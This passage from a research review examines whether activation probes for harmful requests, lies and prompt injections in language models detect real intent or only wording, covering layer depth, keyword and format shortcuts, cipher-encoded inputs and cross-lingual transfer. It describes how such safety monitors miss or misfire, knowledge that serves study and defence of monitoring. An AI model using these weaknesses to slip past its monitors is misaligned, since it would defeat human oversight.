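| A wrong answer to a question about weapons or hacking | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

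The early layer did better only on the two kinds of lie that involve dangerous subjects, and the difference on denials was tiny. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that these lies are mixed up with refusals and with cues from the harmful setting, which would make the early "deception" signal partly a harm signal. Cooney and colleagues also found wrong labels in this type of data.

An AUROC of 0.14 is far below chance, so the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than denials. Perhaps the denials scored low because they resemble ordinary refusals, which are not lies. With suitable training data, both layers worked almost equally well. The early layer therefore contained enough information to separate the answers, but that information could again have been about the setting or the wording.

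Deception is readable about as early as harm when the prompt reveals who is lying. Otherwise, the earliest convincing result is from von Klinski and colleagues' own probe at layer 20 of 80. That is still in the first third of the network, but much later than the fourth layer, where Zhou and colleagues could already read harm in another 80-layer Llama model.

This comparison favors the harm classifiers, because they only had to handle familiar data. When Shah and colleagues tested probes for harm on unfamiliar requests, the best layers were all at layer 11 of 32 or later, which is proportionally no earlier than layer 20 of 80. The models and selection rules differ too much to tell which feature appears first. The deception probe first reached its best score on familiar data at layer 20, so a slightly weaker probe might work several layers earlier.

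## Why can harmful requests be told apart after so few layers?

A request for help building a bomb usually contains the word "bomb", and a single layer can carry information about that word to the last token of the prompt. Lies have no characteristic vocabulary, which is one reason deception is harder to detect in early layers. The arithmetic of the first layer shows how well a probe can perform using words alone.

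### The first layer as a word count

In a chat model, the last token of the template starts with the same vector for every prompt, so Zhou and colleagues' classifiers could only guess before the first layer. Attention then adds information from the rest of the prompt. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head adds a weighted sum to the last token's vector:

head output = a₁Mx₁ + a₂Mx₂ + … + aₙMxₙ

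Here xⱼ is the starting vector of token j, and M is a learned matrix that the model applies to every token. The weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1. Elhage and colleagues point out that once the weights are known, each token's contribution depends only on that token.

The weights come from scores that compare each token with the last one:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Because the last token is always the same, the score sⱼ depends only on which token is at position j and how far it is from the end. Leave distance aside for a moment. Every token t in the vocabulary then has a fixed value f(t) = exp(s). If t occurs c(t) times in the prompt,

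head output = Σ c(t) f(t) Mxₜ / Σ c(t) f(t)

where both sums run over the whole vocabulary. Only the counts c(t) differ from one prompt to another, so the output is a weighted word count (strictly, a token count). A linear probe with weights w gives each token a score u(t) = w·Mxₜ, and its score for the prompt is the weighted average of these:

probe score = Σ c(t) f(t) u(t) / Σ c(t) f(t)

With several heads, the probe adds up several such averages.

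The feed-forward part comes next and works on the last token's vector alone. It can respond to combinations of words, for instance by activating only when "kill" and "process" both occur. But it receives only the word counts, so it produces the same output for two prompts that contain the same words in a different order.

Word order enters only through distance. Attention doesn't account for word order unless the model receives positions explicitly (*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, 2023). Llama models supply positions inside the attention step, so a word near the end of a prompt can count for more or less than the same word near the start. This changes how much each word counts, but it doesn't establish which words belong together.

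Prompt length also affects the result, because the template's tokens take a share of the attention. Suppose they have a combined weight of 10 and each token of the request has a weight of 1. A 10-token request then gets 50% of the attention, and a 14-token request gets 58%. The harmless prompts that GPT-4 and Claude wrote for Zhou and colleagues differed in length by about this much, so the classifiers could have used length to tell the two models' prompts apart.

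Six of the twelve first-layer heads in GPT-2 small behave much like this formula. According to the LessWrong post *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, they average over roughly the previous 50 tokens, giving nearer tokens more weight. Feed-forward neurons then use this average to detect kinds of text, such as Spanish, religious or emotive writing. A simplified formula predicted fairly well which texts would activate these neurons, although individual values were often off by about 0.5. The formula assumes that the last token is always "the". A similar assumption holds in a chat model, because the template ends every prompt with the same token.

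One of the six heads gives more weight to keywords and another to very common words, so the count can reflect how someone writes as well as what they are writing about.

Zhou and colleagues' small network could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones accurately using the output of the first layer of Llama-2-7b-chat. It can only have relied on which tokens occurred, how often, and how far they were from the end of the input.

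### A harmless request with a dangerous word

Word scores that work well on one dataset can fail on a request from outside it. Suppose a probe flags any prompt whose average word score is above 0.5, and every word gets equal attention. In the training data, "kill" and "poison" occur only in harmful requests, so each scores +4. "Python" occurs in a few harmless coding questions, none of which mention killing anything, and scores −1. All other words score 0. The request "kill a Python process", which asks how to stop a running program, then scores

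(4 + 0 − 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75

and the probe flags it. The probe has never needed "Python" to outweigh "kill", because no harmless example contained both.

Suppose the developers add harmless requests of this kind and retrain the probe. The scores then fall to +3 for "kill", −3 for "Python" and −1 for "process".

| Request | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| kill a Python process | 0.75 (flagged) | −0.25 |
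| kill a noisy neighbour | 1.00 (flagged) | 0.75 (flagged) |
| poison a Python developer | 0.75 (flagged) | 0.25 |

Retraining fixes the false alarm, but the probe now misses a request to poison someone that contains "Python", because that word lowers any prompt's score. More data can improve the scores without removing this limit. A neuron that responds to "kill" and "process" together would avoid the problem here, but the model or the probe would need a separate combination for every such case.

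### The same words in a different order

No combination of counts can separate these two requests:

- Help me stop the man who wants to hurt my sister.
- Help me hurt the man who wants to stop my sister.

Both requests contain the same eleven words. If "hurt" scores +4, "stop" scores −1 and the rest score 0, each request averages 3/11, or about 0.27. The two averages would be equal with any other word scores too.

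Position effects can make the scores differ without making them more accurate. Suppose the third word gets 5% of the attention and the ninth gets 15%, because it is nearer the end. The request to stop the man now scores 0.05 × (−1) + 0.15 × 4 = 0.55, so the probe wrongly flags it. The request to hurt him scores 0.05 × 4 + 0.15 × (−1) = 0.05, so the probe misses it.

To classify the two requests correctly for the right reason, the model has to connect each verb with who does it and to whom. In the first request the man wants to hurt someone, whereas in the second the user wants help hurting someone.

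A short phrase could also distinguish the two requests, since "help me hurt" occurs only in the harmful one. The last token can't receive that phrase in the first layer, because attention there operates only on the starting vectors of single tokens. But if the first layer combines "hurt" with the words before it, the second can copy the result to the end of the prompt. The first layer of a 24-layer model in *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers* (2019) did learn features that covered two or three neighbouring words. A probe that separates the two requests at layer 2 might therefore be detecting a phrase rather than a general representation of who is hurting whom.

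### What the next layers add

Before a model can combine words, it often has to assemble them from several tokens, and a probe on the first layer can only count those tokens. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how the 32-layer Llama-2-7B assembles words. They artificially split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "poor" into "po" and "or". They counted a word as reassembled if the activation at its last piece came to resemble the activation for the whole word.

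To locate this step, they patched activations from successful splits into failed ones that ended in the same piece. Copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap between failure and success, more than copying any other single component. The same test on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect. Attention apparently brings in a weak signal about the first piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last piece.

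Words split into two pieces were largely complete after the third layer, and words split into six pieces after the seventh. Of the twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, those with rotary position encoding, the kind used in Llama, took one to five layers, while older designs that learn a separate vector for each position took five to ten.

The study could not include words that a tokenizer always splits, because they have no whole-word activation for comparison. These often include rare chemical and drug names, which are among the most important words for detecting harm. If a model needs as many layers to combine the pieces of these names as it does for artificially split words, a first-layer probe has to recognise them from fragments that may also occur in harmless words.

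*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that early layers also combine the words of a name such as "Beats Music" into a single representation. They presumably do the same with "Molotov cocktail", which would be partly mistaken for a drink if its words were only counted separately.

Models seem to need more layers to work out relations between words. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained probes on two 12-layer models, BERT and GPT-2, to tell whether a noun was the subject or object of a sentence. The probes did well from the earliest layers on typical sentences such as "The chef chopped the onion", where the words alone suggest the answer. On sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef", the probes became accurate only after the middle layers.

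Typical sentences are far more common, so the average over all sentences was high at every layer and hid this delay. Averages over harm datasets may well hide a similar delay, because most harmful requests contain harmful words, and the few requests whose words suggest the wrong label barely affect the average.

When the researchers scrambled each sentence so that no word moved more than two places, the probes did little better than chance on the atypical sentences. The words' approximate positions were evidently not enough.

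### Does meaning replace words with depth?

These results fit an old view that a model's layers process words first, then grammar, then meaning, though the evidence for it was mixed even for BERT. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports that some researchers found basic grammar in lower layers and meaning in higher ones, while others found meaning spread across the whole network.

In 2024, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models generate text in four stages. The model first joins neighbouring tokens into words and names, then builds more abstract features, then turns these into candidate next words, and finally sharpens the choice. Attention to the previous five tokens was strongest in early layers, which fits the first stage. They warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and that several stages can run at once.

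They also found that removing the first layer was catastrophic for the model's performance on ordinary text, and they described that layer as an extension of the token's starting vector. This strengthens the suspicion that the experiments that removed layers to study refusal partly measured general damage to the model.

The June 2026 study *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* gives more reason to doubt that language models move smoothly from words to meaning. It used sets of three sentences. In one set, the first sentence describes a child holding a spoon and looking at a cupcake, and the second gives the same facts in a different order. The third keeps the wording of the first but swaps the spoon and the cupcake, which changes the meaning.

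A layer passed a set if its activations for the first two sentences were closer to each other than either was to the third. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models passed more sets in later layers but still failed many at every layer. Even models trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together did poorly when only a relation or an attribute changed.

The researchers' probes for token identity did best in the earliest layers, worst around the middle, and somewhat better after that. Performance on many tests of meaning also dipped about 40% to 60% of the way through the layers. In that range, then, the models had lost some information about the words without gaining as much about meaning.

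Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found a similar influence of wording in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. Across layers, the models represented "The lawyer saved the author" as closer to "The author saved the lawyer" than to "The author was saved by the lawyer". People judged the passive sentence to be closer. Comparing only the words in each sentence would produce the models' ranking, since the reversed sentence has the same words and the passive one adds two.

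Both studies compared whole activations, which can miss a small difference that later layers still use. Denning and colleagues therefore also trained linear classifiers to detect whether two sentences had the same roles, with little success. But most of these classifiers received the difference between two activations. If reversing the roles moves an activation along some direction, the difference along that direction is zero for matching pairs and either positive or negative for reversed ones, so no single cut-off separates the two groups. The models may well represent roles in a form this test could not detect, and some attention heads in BERT did track them reliably.

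Developers of a monitor can't assume that a deeper layer is less sensitive to wording. Shah and colleagues' results on unfamiliar requests suggest that a probe may still find a useful direction for harm in the middle layers, but developers have to test this for each probe.

### Other explanations for the early signal

The word count explains how information about harm can reach the last token in so few layers. It doesn't explain what the classifiers detect, or why the signal persists in later layers.

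The simplest possible explanation is that classifiers detect differences between datasets. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers that could even tell two writers' harmless prompts apart. When they labelled those prompts at random, accuracy stayed near chance in most models, so the classifiers had found a real difference between the writers.

Pretraining may also explain the early separation. Words that occur in similar texts tend to have similar starting vectors, so a probe that learns a high score for "grenade" will probably give one to "landmine" as well, even if that word wasn't in the probe's training data. This would let a word count work on new requests about familiar subjects, and it fits the finding that base models separate harmful and harmless requests about as well as chat models. GPT-2, which had no safety training, has a first-layer neuron that seems to respond to wars of the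 19th and 20th centuries. But such a signal would mark a dangerous subject, so a history student's harmless question about landmines would also trigger it.

Accuracy may stay high in later layers because information persists in the residual stream. But Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear out old information, so this persistence isn't guaranteed.

Safety training may also have strengthened the early cues. If the training data pair certain words with refusals, the model could learn to give those words more attention in the first layers. Zhao and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that one early layer overfitted to the training prompts. The lexicality study is mild evidence against this, because its results for pretrained and instruction-tuned models were nearly the same up to about the middle of the network. But it measured similarity between everyday sentences,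 so it would not have detected a change limited to a few dangerous words.

These explanations can all be true at once. Each makes a prediction that researchers could test:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The datasets differ in style | The same people write both kinds of request, with equal length and format | Early accuracy falls sharply |
| Pretraining groups dangerous subjects | Run the probes on harmless questions about those subjects, in base and chat models | The probes flag them in both |
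| Early information persists | Apply a probe from an early layer to later layers without retraining it | It keeps working |
| Safety training strengthens early cues | Compare one model before and after safety training, on the same requests | The classes move further apart in the early layers |

To find the layer at which a model starts to use more than word counts, researchers could adapt the chef-and-onion test. They would train a probe at each layer on ordinary requests and test it on pairs like the two requests about the sister. A probe that only counts words has to give both requests in a pair the same answer, so it scores exactly 50%, however well it does on ordinary requests. The harmful verb should come early in half of the harmful requests and late in the other half, so that position effects cancel out. The surrounding words should also vary, or the probe could pass by recognising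 the phrase "help me hurt".

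## Do early-layer probes detect harm, or only words and phrasing?

A probe on the first layer of a chat model can do little more than count words, yet it separates the usual harmful and harmless datasets almost perfectly. Later layers contain more information, but probes trained on them don't necessarily use it.

A probe can rely on alarming words (a lexical shortcut) or on the form of a request (a format shortcut), and each needs a separate test. A question about how to kill a Python process can fool a probe that relies on words. "How do I make a candle?" contains no alarming word, but it can fool a probe that relies on form because it is phrased like "How do I make a bomb?"

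### Accurate on familiar data, unreliable on new data

In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested both shortcuts on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used an SVM probe that read the last token's activation at the last layer. When training and test prompts came from the same collections, accuracy was above 98%.

The group then trained a Naive Bayes classifier on the same prompts, with no language model involved. It counts n-grams, which are single words or runs of two or three words, and adds up a fixed score for each:

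score = log(P(harmful) / P(harmless)) + Σ c(t) log(P(t | harmful) / P(t | harmless))

Here c(t) is how often n-gram t occurs in the prompt, and P(t | harmful) is how common it is in the harmful training prompts. A prompt is classified as harmful if its score is positive. This method's accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, with most results above 95%. Accuracy on these datasets therefore can't be used to tell whether a probe detects harm or counts words, though this doesn't prove that the probes count words.

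Wang and colleagues tested probes out of distribution, on datasets not used in training. For each model, they trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, which gave 14 probes in total. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, another harmless set. They missed most of the prompts in two other harmful sets, flagging 0% to 30.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of AdvBench.

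HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so these figures depend heavily on the probe's threshold. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 5, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 2.5. The probe then classifies 99.4% of prompts correctly. If every score drops by 3 on a new source, the probe flags only 31% of harmful prompts, although it still ranks almost every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Lowering the threshold by 3 would restore the original accuracy.

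The Dolly results suggest that this was not the only problem. At the chosen threshold, nine of the 14 probes did worse than flagging prompts at random, because they flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. Five did the same with AdvBench.

This result could occur if the probe learned to detect sentence form instead of harm. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of commands. A probe that classified questions as harmful and commands as harmless would do well on its training sources but miss most of AdvBench, where the harmful requests are also commands.

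### Replacing the harm and keeping the phrasing

To test whether the probes relied on phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with innocent ones, keeping the grammar and length the same. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of the new prompts as harmful, with an accuracy of only 8% to 37%. When GPT-4o then reworded the innocent prompts, accuracy largely recovered.

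The table gives the percentage of prompts classified correctly by probes that had Alpaca as their harmless training data.

| Source | Model | Original (harmful) | Harm replaced (harmless) | Replaced and reworded (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| HarmBench | Gemma-3-4B | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
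| | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The middle column is strong evidence of a format shortcut, because the probes still flagged the prompts after the alarming words were removed. The last column is weaker evidence. These probes tend to classify unfamiliar text as harmless, and a probe with that bias would classify the reworded prompts correctly regardless of what it had learned. The experiment lacks a control in which the original harmful prompts are reworded in the same way. If the probes stopped flagging those too, their classifications would clearly depend on phrasing.

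To test for the lexical shortcut, the group used prompts from the XSTest benchmark that are harmless but contain alarming words, such as the question about the Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Phrasing could explain some of these false alarms, since many XSTest prompts are how-to questions like those in the harmful collections. The two experiments show that phrasing alone can trigger a probe, and that alarming words probably contribute.

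Changing the classifier made little difference. On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also classified only about 23% to 30% of the innocent replacements correctly.

### Is the first layer worse than the others?

Wang and colleagues repeated the AdvBench test at three depths in three models, using BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca as training data. The Llama figures appeared earlier.

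| Model | Layer | Familiar data | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | First | 94.2% | 24.0% |
| | Middle | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First | 97.9% | 23.3% |
| | Middle | 99.6% | 31.7% |
| | Last | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| | Middle | 99.9% | 46.0% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 43.4% |

The group stresses that every layer fails, and none of them would make a usable monitor. But the first layer was the worst in all three models, 13.5 to 18.4 percentage points behind the best. This would be expected if deeper layers add information beyond word counts. It could also be another threshold effect, because a probe that flags more prompts of every kind will catch more of AdvBench. False-alarm rates on Dolly at each layer would settle which explanation is right, but the group reports them only for the last layer.

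Safety training did not improve the probes' scores much either. On AdvBench, probes scored 33.1%, 46.7% and 45.7% on the base versions of these models and 34.2%, 41.7% and 43.4% on the chat versions.

The models did far better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them whether each prompt was harmful, with 96.5% to 100% accuracy on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this knowledge. The claim that the models understand harmfulness needs a harder test, because a word counter can also separate these four datasets quite well. The researchers do not report asking the models about the innocent replacements or the XSTest prompts, where an answer based on words or phrasing would have been wrong.

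Asking a model to judge a prompt also changes its computation, and may lead it to compute a verdict that it would not otherwise represent at the last token. Still, a detector that reads activations can work on unfamiliar attacks, as Latent Guard's results on persuasive jailbreaks showed.

### Do probes beat word counts?

Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the words but no activations, shows how much the activations add. The usual choice is TF-IDF, which counts words and gives less weight to those that occur in many texts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained such a baseline on words and word pairs. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks, which leaves little room for a probe to do better. On sentiment, probes reached 0.97 and beat the baseline by 13 percentage points. Sentiment depends more on context than toxicity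 does in these datasets, so a probe has more room to improve on the baseline.

Misleading prompts provide a sharper comparison. In *Structured but Silent* (October 2026), Choo, Song and colleagues studied whether models represent what a request will require. They labelled each request on three properties: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. They trained a probe for each property on 1,600 requests, and also trained several text-only classifiers.

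They then wrote 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. For example, one request states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the answer is already in the request. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Each of the first three rows covers the requests designed to mislead about that row's property.

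| Property | Layer of the probe | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 14 | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Needs processing | 7 | 67.1% | 44.3% |
| Changes something | 16 | 97.3% | 79.5% |
| All three correct | | 60.45% | 38.64% |

On ordinary test requests, the probes got all three properties right 94.0% of the time, and word counts did so 83.3% of the time. Misleading wording lowered both scores, but word counts fell more. A separate text-embedding model, which turns whole sentences into vectors, did no better than word counts on the misleading requests. The other three chat models gave similar results, with probes scoring between 58% and 62%.

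These probes use something beyond word counts, and one did so at layer 7 of 32, within the first third of the model. The early layer is the more surprising result, because the information there had passed through only a few rounds of attention. But Choo and colleagues chose each probe's layer using ordinary requests and tested only that layer on the misleading ones, so we don't know whether layer 3 would also have beaten word counts. The properties they tested are also unrelated to harm, and recognising that a request needs arithmetic may take fewer steps than recognising a harmful purpose.

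The study also contradicts one of Wang and colleagues' findings. When Choo and colleagues gave Llama four examples and asked it to label the ordinary requests, it got all three properties right only 68.0% of the time, well below the probes. Asking a model is therefore not always a better way than probing to find out what it represents.

### Keywords can mislead a probe that reads every layer

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that combine activations from every layer and score a conversation token by token to detect requests about biological or chemical weapons. If probes relied on shortcuts only because they read the wrong layer, these probes should not rely on them.

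The group found that earlier probes of this kind often raised false alarms on harmless biology, even though their training data included plenty of it. One earlier probe flagged a novelist's question about whether "Neo-Ebola" was a believable name for a fictional disease. The researchers blame the way these probes combine scores, which lets a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. Their own probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, and its training penalises uneven scores on harmless conversations.

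One test of reliance on keywords combined 64 biological terms with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues and typo corrections. Claude models wrote the prompts and removed any that looked at all suspicious, leaving 448. Every probe and a language model fine-tuned as a classifier did worse on this test than on the ordinary ones. The new probe's AUROC was only 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points higher than the earlier probe's. The gain may have been small because neighbouring windows overlap, so a single extreme token can still raise all eight. The new probe also mistook advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease, for a real threat.

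Another experiment in the study was more favorable to probes. The researchers encoded conversations in five ciphers, for instance by replacing each letter with a number. Probes trained on plain text had AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.67 on the encoded versions. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to read the ciphers, the same probes, unchanged, had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99.

The original words were no longer in the input, so the probes must have relied on something the model recovered from it, which could still be the identity of a dangerous word. A model that decodes a cipher into "anthrax" may represent the word much as if the user had typed it, and a probe that detects only keywords would then still work. A cipher therefore rules out the possibility that the probes rely on the input tokens, but they may still rely on the decoded words.

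### Matched texts expose the shortcut

A direct way to remove a shortcut is to compare texts that differ only in the property of interest, as Kale and Vishwanath did in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (October 2026). A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a file. Probes for injections usually score very well, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 in this study.

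A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the length of the texts reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, without using a language model. It could do this because injections in the test data appear at predictable points and make the text longer.

They therefore built four versions of each attack, all at the same point in the same task. A "clean twin" omits the injection. A "look-alike" keeps the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. A third version gives a human reader a harmless instruction, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop. The fourth keeps the attacker's request but drops the formatting, and it is the only version a probe should flag.

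They trained one set of probes on the standard data and another on the same data plus clean twins, look-alikes and unformatted attacks. The table shows the median share flagged across six open models.

| Text | Standard, familiar applications | Matched, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | Matched, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
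| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Unformatted attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probes flagged nearly every text that resembled an attack, even those with no injection. Adding matched examples to the training data removed most of these false alarms. Part of the improvement came from using a different classifier, but that classifier still flagged 59% of the matched texts without injections when trained on the standard data. In new applications, the probes trained with matched examples missed many unformatted attacks, partly because their scores were lower overall and the threshold stayed the same.

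Kale and Vishwanath also trained a TF-IDF classifier on the same matched data. In familiar applications, it distinguished formatted attacks from their clean counterparts about as well as the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.99 against the probe's 0.98. In new applications it did better than the probe, at 0.99 against 0.92, probably because the formatted attacks all use the same stock phrases. When the attacks lacked this formatting, their wording was less of a clue, and the probe did better in new applications, at 0.85 against 0.78.

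In new applications, probes on the earliest layers were worst at separating attacks from their clean counterparts. The middle layer was best in three of the six models and scored 0.04 below the best layer in two more. In the sixth, Qwen3.5-9B, the best layers were early but not the very first, and the middle layer scored 0.08 below them. On the probes' own training sources, scores were near 1.0 at most layers. This is the clearest evidence so far that the very first layers lose most when the source changes. But these attacks were injections, which differ from harmful requests because recognising an injection means comparing a text with what the user asked for.

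### Does the signal carry over to other languages?

A probe that relies on English words should do poorly on Hindi prompts, so translation is a good way to test for that reliance. A translated question is still a question, though, and a long prompt usually stays long, so translation is a poor test of whether the probe relies on format.

A probe that He and colleagues trained only on English conversations had an AUROC of 0.9966 on other languages, almost the same as the 0.9974 of a probe trained on many languages. English vocabulary alone can't explain this result. But the harmful examples came from people deliberately attacking a model and the harmless ones from ordinary chats. These conversations probably differ in length and structure in any language, and the probe may be detecting those differences. The probe also read all layers at once, so the result doesn't show which layers carry the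 signal shared across languages.

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes on individual layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) and Aya-Expanse-8B (32 layers), using English prompts. The harmless examples were either easy negatives, which are ordinary prompts, or hard negatives, which resemble harmful ones. The probes did best in early to middle layers with easy negatives, but in much later layers with hard negatives. The paper interprets this as a sign that recognising harm itself requires more computation than spotting a surface cue.

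That fits the other evidence, but which layer scores best means little if many layers score almost equally, as they probably do with easy negatives. The study also reports transfer to other languages only at the best layer for each kind of example, so it does not compare how early and late probes transfer. With hard negatives, transfer became worse for languages that are less common in training data.

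Two studies used sparse autoencoders to look for features that languages share. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the features most closely linked to toxicity overlapped most between languages in the middle layers, and less near the first and last layers. The overlap varied between pairs of languages but was large enough for features found in English to detect toxic text in other languages.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, covered every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in eight languages. For each language and layer, they picked the five features most informative about whether the model's reply would be harmful, and another five for harmless replies. They measured sharing as

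overlap = features on both languages' lists / features on either list

Two lists of five features that share one feature have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11. In the first third of the layers, the average overlap was at most 0.096 for any pair of languages, or less than one shared feature. It rose sharply in the middle third. For German and Chinese in Gemma, it reached 0.43, which is equivalent to sharing three of five features.

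Early features also carried almost no information about the reply in any language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that safety computation does not begin in the early layers. Their data can't support a claim that broad, because the labels describe the model's reply, not the request. All the requests were risky questions, and they used the features to predict which ones the model would answer harmfully. Layer 5 could encode every request as risky without its features differing between the requests the model answers harmfully and those it answers safely.

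In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found a larger role for an early layer by changing the model. They scaled the output of one layer at a time up and down and counted how many safe replies to harmful requests this gained or lost in 18 languages. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 8 (the ninth, counting from 0) mattered in many of the languages. Other layers mattered only in some, such as layers 12 to 14 for Japanese and Korean.

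Layer 8 is in the first third of the model, so at least one early layer affects safe replies well beyond English. As with layer removal, the effect could partly reflect general damage to the model. Li and colleagues also examined sparse autoencoder features that respond to harmful requests. At layer 3, these mostly concerned single ideas such as "spying" and "lying". At layer 7, they included scenarios such as making a bomb, and at layer 11, illicit requests and hiding evidence. This suggests that the features shift from words to intent, but doesn't demonstrate it, because the list contains only a few representative features per layer and a keyword could activate many of them.

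### An experiment that could settle the question

Testing whether early-layer probes detect harm or only wording requires matched prompts, a text-only baseline, and test data from sources not used to train the probe. Each of these studies has part of this design, but none applies all of it to harmful requests at every layer.

The prompts could come in groups of four that vary harm and alarming words independently:

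| Prompt | Harmful | Alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill my neighbour? | Yes | Yes |
| How do I kill a Python process? | No | Yes |
| How do I keep my neighbour from ever waking up? | Yes | No |
| How do I keep my neighbour from waking up? | No | No |

A detector that responds only to "kill" ranks the first two prompts above the others. When each harmful prompt is compared with each harmless one, the detector scores the harmful prompt higher once, lower once and the same twice, which is an AUROC of 0.5. All four prompts are questions, so sentence type doesn't separate them either. The researchers would rewrite every group as commands and as statements to check that a probe's ranking holds when the phrasing changes. They could also add pairs with the same words in a different order, like the two requests about the sister.

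Several independent teams should write the prompts, and each should supply all four kinds in equal numbers. The writer's style then reveals nothing about the label. The researchers would train on some teams' prompts, test on the others', and calculate for every layer l

gain(l) = AUROC of the probe at layer l − AUROC of the text-only baseline

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it avoids the difficulty with AdvBench. The baselines should include a word-count model and a sentence-embedding model, both trained on the same prompts as the probe.

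Researchers should also train every probe twice, once on ordinary collections such as AdvBench and Alpaca, and once on the matched groups. A probe at layer 5 might fail after ordinary training because the layer encodes only words, or because words were the easiest cue in the data. If matched training produces a clear gain at layer 5, the layer had the information and the first probe missed it because of its training data. If matched training produces no gain at layer 5 but a large one at layer 12, layer 5 doesn't yet represent harm in a form that such a probe can read.

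## At which layers should steering vectors be added?

In several experiments, the best layer for steering a model was not the best layer for reading it with a probe. Developers have often used probe results to choose where to steer. For example, if a probe detects harm at layer 12, they might add a vector at that layer to make the model more cautious.

### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study of facts rather than safety, tested whether the layers that carry a fact are also the best ones to edit. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, could complete correctly, such as that Paris is in France.

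To locate a fact, they used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors for "Paris", which made the model lose the answer. Then they copied in the original outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward parts and measured how much of the answer's probability came back:

tracing effect = (P(restored) − P(noised)) / (P(original) − P(noised))

If noise lowers the probability of "France" from 0.9 to 0.1 and the copied outputs raise it to 0.5, the effect is 0.5.

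The experiment used ROME, which changes a fact by editing the weights of one layer's feed-forward part so that the model gives a chosen false answer. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), although edits there should have worked best for facts with a large tracing effect. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and the tracing effect explained 1.6%.

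The first figure is less impressive than it looks because average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the rest. But the main result held up in further tests with four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact. After accounting for which layer was edited, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success.

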